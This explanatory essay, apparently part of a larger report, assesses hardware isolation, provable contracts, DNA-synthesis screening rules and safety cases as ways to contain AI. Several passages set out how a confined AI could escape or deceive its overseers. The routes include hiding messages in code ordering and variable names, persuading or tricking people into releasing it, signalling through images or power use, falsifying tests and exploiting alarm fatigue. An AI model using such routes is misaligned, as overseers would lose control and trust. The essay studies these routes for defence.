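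Screening software does better when its makers know what to look for. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes a test of screening tools on proteins of concern that AI had redesigned to look unlike the natural versions. At first, some of the tools did not detect them reliably. After their makers updated them, the tools detected on average 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that computer predictions rated most likely to keep their function. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one known kind of redesign, and the predictions may be wrong about which sequences work.

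Checking customers is also becoming cheaper. In a comparison published in 2026, an AI model with access to publication records and sanctions lists passed about 90 percent of the checks in a test, while human screeners passed about 80 percent. Using the model reduced the cost per customer from about $14 to $1.18, including a person's time to review the result.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 that show how far the industry still has to go. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets these targets, an attacker could choose the weakest supplier, so they also want to prevent outsiders from working out which suppliers might let an order through. That conflicts somewhat with provable contracts,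 which people can trust because the rules are public. A partial solution would be to publish the proof that every machine obeys the screening service but keep the service's list secret.

### The rules in 2026

The US government long relied on voluntary guidance. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the federal agency for public health emergencies, says the government had no authority to regulate sales of most synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy tied to research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027.

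- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions.
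- The standards agency NIST maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests suppliers and screening services with simulated attacks.

Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The procedure for benchtop machines closely resembles the four steps described above. The main difference is that NIST will test the machines, with no proof required. A proof that no file can open the valves without approval would also be useful for a device that accepts files from a laboratory's network.

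The policy has large gaps. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and NTI adds that a future administration could change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a news report in Chinese, includes further concerns from several specialists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only newly sold synthesizers, while many older ones remain in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy as a start but found some of its key terms vague.

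Congress could extend the rules to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill, but neither has become law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American companies that make DNA in signing an open letter for mandatory screening.

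A US law would still not apply to a supplier that sells only abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

### Robots and general-purpose factories

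Tegmark and Omohundro extend the same idea to robots, drones and factories but do not work out rules for them. One of their suggestions for AI chips is that the chips work only in permitted places. Some makers of precision machine tools already do something similar to comply with export controls. They fit a motion sensor that locks the machine if someone moves it, and only the manufacturer can unlock it.

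This rule is simple because it doesn't depend on what the machine is making. A rule about products would be at least as difficult as the one for DNA, because the same machine tool can cut parts for a water pump or a weapon, and it is often hard to tell from a single part what the finished product will be. A factory run by AI could also make parts for more machines, including ones without locks. Limits on robots and factories therefore seem most practical where they restrict something physical and easy to measure, such as location, speed or the supply of a rare material.

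### Earlier proposals for nanotechnology

People worried about nanotechnology considered many of these problems earlier. Peterson and colleagues distinguish four levels of nanotechnology, from today's chemistry and biotechnology to factories that could quickly build large objects with every atom in a chosen place. They expected the fourth level to be decades away and considered deliberate misuse a greater danger than accidents. Such factories could make anything that biotechnology can, so a world protected against them would also be protected against engineered viruses.

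K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised these ideas, argued that people could analyse atomically precise machines long before they could build them, an approach he called exploratory engineering. Such machines should also be easier to model than today's devices in some respects, because two parts with the same atoms in the same places would be identical. Today's transistors differ slightly even within the same type, enough to change the frequency of the evolved oscillators.

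Heat would still make the parts vibrate. For a part held in place with stiffness *k*ₛ at temperature T, the typical displacement is

√(*k*T / *k*ₛ),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, this gives about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of an atom's width. An engineer could therefore calculate how often a part would be far enough out of place to cause an error. The result would still be a probability, as Omohundro expected for all physical systems, and radiation could still knock atoms out of place. Since nobody has built such a factory, nobody knows how many effects the models leave out. A machine that is easy to model may also be easy to turn into a weapon.

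Drexler proposed using the time between design and construction to prepare a defence, which he called an active shield. In the version Peterson and colleagues describe, many automatic systems would watch for attacks and faults in one another, and immediately act against any system that broke the rules. The designs would be public, and all countries would switch on their parts at the same moment.

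Peterson and colleagues doubt that this would work. Whichever country could build the system first might attack before its rivals were ready. Even a country that did not want a war might strike first because it feared that another would. They see "no simple answer" to this problem. Limits on AI chips could create the same danger if one side believed the other was about to leave the agreement.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

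Any system that checks what people make also collects information about them. Peterson and colleagues estimate that preventing biological attacks would require about as much monitoring as in a surveillance state. They argue that today's surveillance is not enough, since it has not stopped even the huge illegal drug trade. The objection to surveillance is weakest for advanced chips, since inspectors could watch a few dozen factories without watching the public, and much stronger for benchtop machines in thousands of laboratories.

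Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds of monitoring. In the first, the government watches everyone, which invites abuse. In the second, the public can also watch the government, which limits abuse, but nobody has any privacy. They prefer a third, in which automatic systems let no person see the data unless it meets criteria agreed in advance. Their example is ThinThread, an experimental system at the US National Security Agency that kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later used a similar system without these protections.

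That history suggests that a technical safeguard does little good if the operator can remove it. Provable contracts might help, because outsiders could check that a machine still ran the agreed rules. Cryptographers have also developed ways to screen a DNA order without revealing the sequence to the screening service, which would protect privacy and trade secrets.

Another objection is that whoever approves orders or issues chip licences gains great power. Such a body could block a rival's research or favour established companies, and Hopkins lists industry capture of the regulator among the risks of DNA screening. Tegmark and Omohundro's contracts would make abuse harder because they include agreed procedures for changing the rules, but someone still has to write the first rules.

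Aguirre replies that without limits, power will become more concentrated, because a few companies would control AI that can do most people's work. That is a serious argument for some kind of control, but a less convincing one for any particular control, since a cap on new chips would also protect the companies and governments that already own the most chips. Peterson and colleagues would rather spread advanced AI among many owners who keep one another in check. This avoids a central authority, but it also gives powerful systems to more owners, and a single one with a DNA synthesizer may be enough to cause a disaster.

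## What isolation leaves uncovered

Even if the chip matches its design, the proofs hold, nothing leaks through timing or radio, and every DNA synthesizer checks its orders, an AI could still put something dangerous into an output that its supervisors allow, or persuade a person to act for it. People could also write the wrong rule, run the same AI on an ordinary computer, or switch the isolation off because it slows them down.

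The table lists the main guarantees from the earlier sections and what each one depends on.

| Property | Premises | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| The chip runs only programs with a valid proof | The checker, the hardware and the formal account of the instruction set are correct | Harm that the rule permits, including anything a neural network writes |
| A program cannot change another program's memory | The kernel's proof applies to this processor, no bits flip, and devices cannot write to memory freely | Leaks of secrets; harmful requests through permitted channels |
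| A program cannot learn another program's data | The same, and the formal model includes every channel | Channels missing from the model; anything sent through a permitted channel |
| Programs that take turns on a core cannot affect each other's timing | The hardware can divide or erase everything they share | Programs running at the same time on other cores; the timing of a program's own answers |
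| The AI's cores cannot overwrite the supervisor | The wiring matches the design | Harmful requests that the supervisor approves |
| The chip stops without a licence | The signing keys are secret, the signature scheme is sound, and nobody has altered the chip | What a licensed chip computes; chips without an off-switch |
| The synthesizer makes only approved sequences | The secure hardware alone controls the valves, and nobody has stolen the approval key | Approved sequences that are dangerous; other synthesizers |

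Better engineering can make the premises more likely to hold and remove a few entries, such as timing, from the last column. But most of the entries there involve things the designers meant to allow or machines they never controlled.

A rule can also be wrong when its proof is right. The rule for the hypothetical X-ray cabinet is that the beam is never on while the door is open. If the cabinet is large enough to climb into, the beam may come on with a person shut inside, and all three checks still pass. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents it as an advantage that people have to judge only the short statement at the end of a proof, while a machine checks the rest. That works well for a statement as short as the cabinet's rule, although even this one leaves a dangerous case uncovered. A rule for an AI that runs a laboratory would be much longer and leave more such cases uncovered.

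### How much a permitted channel can carry

An AI that may answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions releases at most 1,000 bits, provided that the answers come at fixed times and it can't refuse to answer. If it may also answer "don't know", the limit rises to

1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) suggests a stricter version for an AI that may be superintelligent, in which a device shuffles a small number of yes-or-no answers before anyone reads them. If the original order cannot be recovered, readers learn only how many answers were yes. For 1,000 answers there are 1,001 possible totals, so the answers reveal at most log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits. This would be useful for little beyond polling 1,000 copies of the AI on a single question.

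| Permitted output | Most it can carry | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers, shuffled | 10 bits | A poll on one question |
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers, in order | 1,000 bits | Checking ideas that people already have |
| A 500-word report, from a vocabulary of 20,000 words | About 7,100 bits | Advice and explanations |
| A one-megabyte program | 8 million bits | Most software work |

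A thousand bits would hold three 256-bit keys. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes and would need 3,008 one-bit answers, so it would fit in the third row but not the second.

The task determines much of a program's content, but a programmer still has many free choices. If 100 functions can appear in any order, the choice of order can carry

log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits,

which is enough for two keys. If the AI also picks each of 1,000 variable names from 16 equally sensible ones, it can hide another 4,000 bits. A reviewer could read every line and find nothing wrong. The supervisor could sort the functions and rename the variables before releasing the program, which would close both channels, but the AI could still encode a message in its choice between equally good algorithms.

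Counting bits helps protect secrets, but it is a poor way to measure harm. If engineers ask whether a reactor design is safe, one false "yes" may be enough to cause a disaster. A report of 7,100 bits can contain bad advice even if it has no hidden message.

### Persuasion and inconvenience

An AI could escape isolated hardware by persuading someone with access to release it. Babcock and his co-authors cite the AI box experiment, researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk a guard into releasing it. They conclude that human weaknesses make containment difficult. These were informal games between people, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed, but they do show that conversation can be a means of escape.

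An AI could also try to manipulate people other than its official operator. Babcock and colleagues point out that it could hide messages in images it produces, or vary its computation so that the power-use graphs spell something out. Someone with no training might then do something that looks harmless, such as plugging in a cable. The usual advice is to let very few people deal with the AI and to screen and train them, but those few may face extremely clever trickery.

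The guidelines also recommend keeping certain information from the AI, such as personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and manuals for its own hardware. The guidelines call this feasible because researchers control everything a confined AI learns from. That was a fair assumption in 2017, when their example was a program that played Atari games. It does not hold for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, whose training data already includes psychology books and probably the guidelines themselves. Withholding information also conflicts with teaching an AI what people value, since knowing what people value helps it manipulate them.

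Babcock and colleagues sort containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is convenient enough for almost anyone to use. Medium containment adds modest costs, for instance for specialised hardware or constant outside supervision. Heavy containment includes the shuffled answers and running the AI entirely on encrypted data. Babcock and colleagues expect developers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. Most of the hardware in the earlier sections would count as medium, so people would be more likely to use it.

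Even with isolated hardware, a researcher may disable an important safeguard to get around a limitation, much as owners of graphics processors leave error correction off to gain speed. False alarms also tempt technicians to ignore every alarm. If a tripwire, an automatic check that shuts the AI down when something looks wrong, gives a false alarm on one request in 10,000, and the AI makes 100,000 requests a day, the tripwire will stop the work ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If the AI also sets it off once a year with a real escape attempt, only one alarm in 3,651 will be real.

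The guidelines recommend several layers that work in different ways, so that one flaw doesn't compromise them all. They also recommend detectors in the outer layers that the AI can't study. Developers should test the container with the tools AI researchers use and leave time for independent experts to attack it. An air gap alone is not enough, because it doesn't stop an AI from falsifying its tests or tampering with the computer it runs on.

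Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a temporary measure. They want to use it for testing AI systems until developers can build systems that don't need it.

### Computers outside the scheme

Copies of an AI can end up on computers that nobody has isolated, as the leak of Meta's language model showed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, therefore make secure weights a prerequisite for any argument that relies on restricting an AI. Developers who publish their models' weights can't meet this prerequisite.

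Isolation can give those who use it more time, but it can't make the world safe if others don't use it. Omohundro has acknowledged this problem. His designs for a safe long-term future require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger before it exists. When a critic objected that a hostile AI could build its own computers underground or in space, Omohundro replied that countries might agree to networks of sensors that provably report only a specified event, such as a hidden data centre. He said he did not yet understand how this would unfold.

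### What can a proof be about?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical or social world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land safely or that the computer's transistors would keep working. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20 percent of the risk to software. If perfect software removed only that share, the failure rate would fall from about 50 to 40 percent.

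Dickson's stronger claim is that nobody can model the most important AI threats. Proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need to start from data about a particular body. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because the harm depends on who repeats a statement and in what context.

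Omohundro replied that he wanted to secure infrastructure against a specified class of attackers. A designer would state what the attacker can do and what must not happen, such as the leak of a cryptographic key, and then build a system that can be proven to prevent it. This requires no model of the human body. Even for DNA, he had in mind a machine that obeys a biosafety board's list of permitted sequences. Omohundro has accepted that verification works best at lower levels, such as chips and operating systems, and that the AI itself and society are "more challenging".

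Dickson and Omohundro were partly arguing about different claims. Dickson is right about the broader ambitions in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, which presents provable safety as the only path to controllable AI. Omohundro's narrower claim is the one relevant to isolation, and the verified kernels support it, at least for software. But a proof against specified attackers also requires someone to specify what they might attack. One participant in the debate imagined a program that triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet by exchanging ordinary requests with it. No proof about the program can rule this out unless the model includes the server's code, and the program's builder can't include every server in the world.

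Omohundro also argued that physics already has a complete theory of everyday matter. Others replied that engineers can't work from that theory alone. They said nobody could use only the fundamental equations to work out which kinds of ice form under high pressure, and that in practice people combine theory with measurements at many levels. Their position seems stronger, because a complete theory helps a designer only if it yields a model that someone can calculate with. The evolved oscillators showed this on a much smaller scale.

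Some critics doubt that anyone can specify safety. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, who had a background in cryptography, recalled that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler concepts, and doubted that the philosophy of human values would progress enough. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people around it. He challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who studies both the uses and the dangers of engineered organisms. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists can't account for about 40 percent of human RNA, so part of what a model of the biology would need is unknown.

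David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, defended a narrower use, with self-driving cars as the example. A car can follow formal rules about distance and right of way, and one can prove that a car which follows them will not cause a collision, given certain assumptions. A simple version of such a rule requires a gap to any stationary obstacle of at least

*vt* + *v*² / 2*b*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *b* the braking deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and brakes that manage 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 30 metres. On ice that cuts *b* to 1.5, it needs 90. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but a car that relies on the first figure will hit the obstacle on an icy road.

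Manheim originally wrote that provably safe cars would only have accidents if their sensors failed. After critics raised slippery roads and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly, Manheim changed this to say that the cars would only cause accidents if their sensors failed. Manheim also accepted a suggestion to call such systems provably safe "modulo assumptions", meaning that the claim holds only if the listed assumptions do. Researchers could then measure progress by how many assumptions they remove. The same qualifier would describe isolated hardware more accurately too.

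### How the positions shifted in 2025

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers Dickson by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if it does, even though the model doesn't give the exact temperature. A safety proof often needs only such a bound. Ammann calls a model a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability, and it can cover a short period. A monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system if reality departs from the model.

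Sound overapproximation works well for temperatures. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology, and how much useful work would remain if AI did only what people could verify. If nobody knows the limits of persuasion, a sound model has to allow that a listener might do anything after talking to the AI. Designers could then prove a conversation safe only if it would be harmless whatever the listener did next. They can accept a model this cautious for the valves of a DNA synthesizer, but it would forbid almost everything for an AI that gives advice.

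Another critic in the same discussion called the hope of verifying any non-trivial safety property "risible", but welcomed the monitors. A third participant thought most of the programme would come too late, but would keep the part about securing software.

By October 2025 some supporters had moved in that direction themselves. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty rejects writing human values into a specification and proving that an AI meets it, since an AI under pressure to satisfy the specification would exploit any flaw in it. He also considers proofs about neural networks a dead end, because the resources they require grow too fast even for toy models. His proposal, which is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's original chip, is an AI that can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by its overseers.

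Most participants now agree that verified software and hardware are worth having, but they still disagree about how much danger would remain. Hatfield-Dodds argues that verified tools cannot replace other work on AI safety, partly because an AI confined to provable tasks would lose out to one without that limit.

### The argument from undecidability

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* mentions a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that nobody can contain a superintelligence, but says the proof does not apply to protection outside the AI's own code. Impossibility proofs of this kind rest on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

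1. Suppose that a checker H could decide, for every program, whether it will ever send a forbidden message.
2. Take any program Q. Write a new program P that simulates Q without sending anything and, if Q stops, sends the forbidden message.
3. P sends the message exactly when Q stops, so H's verdict on P reveals whether Q stops.
4. H would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No such checker exists.

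This argument is valid, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A chip that requires a proof can reject P without determining what P would do. It will also reject some harmless programs, which is a drawback but not dangerous. Real computers also have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle, though rarely in practice.

A hardware limit avoids the question. If P runs on a computer with its outgoing cable cut, the message does not leave by that cable, whether or not Q stops. A device can't enforce noninterference by blocking a forbidden step, because noninterference is defined by comparing two runs of a system, and a device that observes only one run can't tell whether the property holds. Establishing noninterference takes a proof about the design, which covers every possible sequence of actions and so also doesn't require predicting what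 any particular program will do.

The problem returns when the rule concerns what an output will do elsewhere. If an AI writes software for a customer and the supervisor has to decide whether it will ever cause harm on the customer's computer, the supervisor has the same task as H. Requiring a proof with each program helps here too, if someone can define the harm. Dougherty adds that most useful code is simple enough for proofs. A program that crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers is false would be hard to verify, but a competent reviewer would reject it as bad code anyway.

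Undecidability is therefore a poor argument against isolation but a fairly good one against perfect content filters. Isolation and filtering are easy to confuse because "containment" can mean either.

### Isolation in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues compare the possible arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant, is in jail, does not steal, or is someone whom a trusted security chief has declared harmless. Isolation is the jail. The argument for it has two parts:

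- The AI can influence the world only through a few intended channels.
- The AI can't cause a catastrophe through those channels.

Clymer and colleagues rate isolation strong on practicality, meaning that a leading company could put it in place within about a year. They also rate it strong on maximum strength, meaning that at its best it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level without help from other arguments. But they rate it weak on scalability, reasoning that an isolated AI could not automate half of the intellectual work in a large economy because most of that work requires contact with the world.

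The example is an air-gapped AI that deals with a few trusted developers, and the rating seems fair for that case. A less restricted AI could do a great deal of valuable work by writing software all day through a monitored channel, but the second part of the argument would then be much harder to defend, as the figures for hidden messages suggest. Provable hardware strengthens only the first part. That is still a gain, because a sound proof about the channels doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable. An argument from failed escape attempts does weaken, because testers may miss plans that a superhuman AI would think of.

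Proofs about the AI's own behaviour get almost the opposite ratings, weak on practicality but strong on maximum strength and scalability. Clymer and colleagues knew of no formal property that would fully justify trusting an AI. Proving things about the container is much easier, but the container limits how much useful work the AI can do.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts formal verification as evidence that containment holds, and says reviewers should check that the verified model matches the system as built and that its assumptions are traceable. Reviewers can check only the assumptions that someone has written down. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts prepare a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators weigh it against the developer's case. For isolated hardware, these experts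 could look for channels that the developer's model omits, such as a radio signal or a helpful employee.

Outside review also depends on a clear top-level claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that an AI lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. Before the review began, Mary Phuong clarified for the reviewers what the top-level claim was meant to be. A developer who claims that a system is "isolated" would likewise need to explain what that claim means, preferably in the safety case itself.
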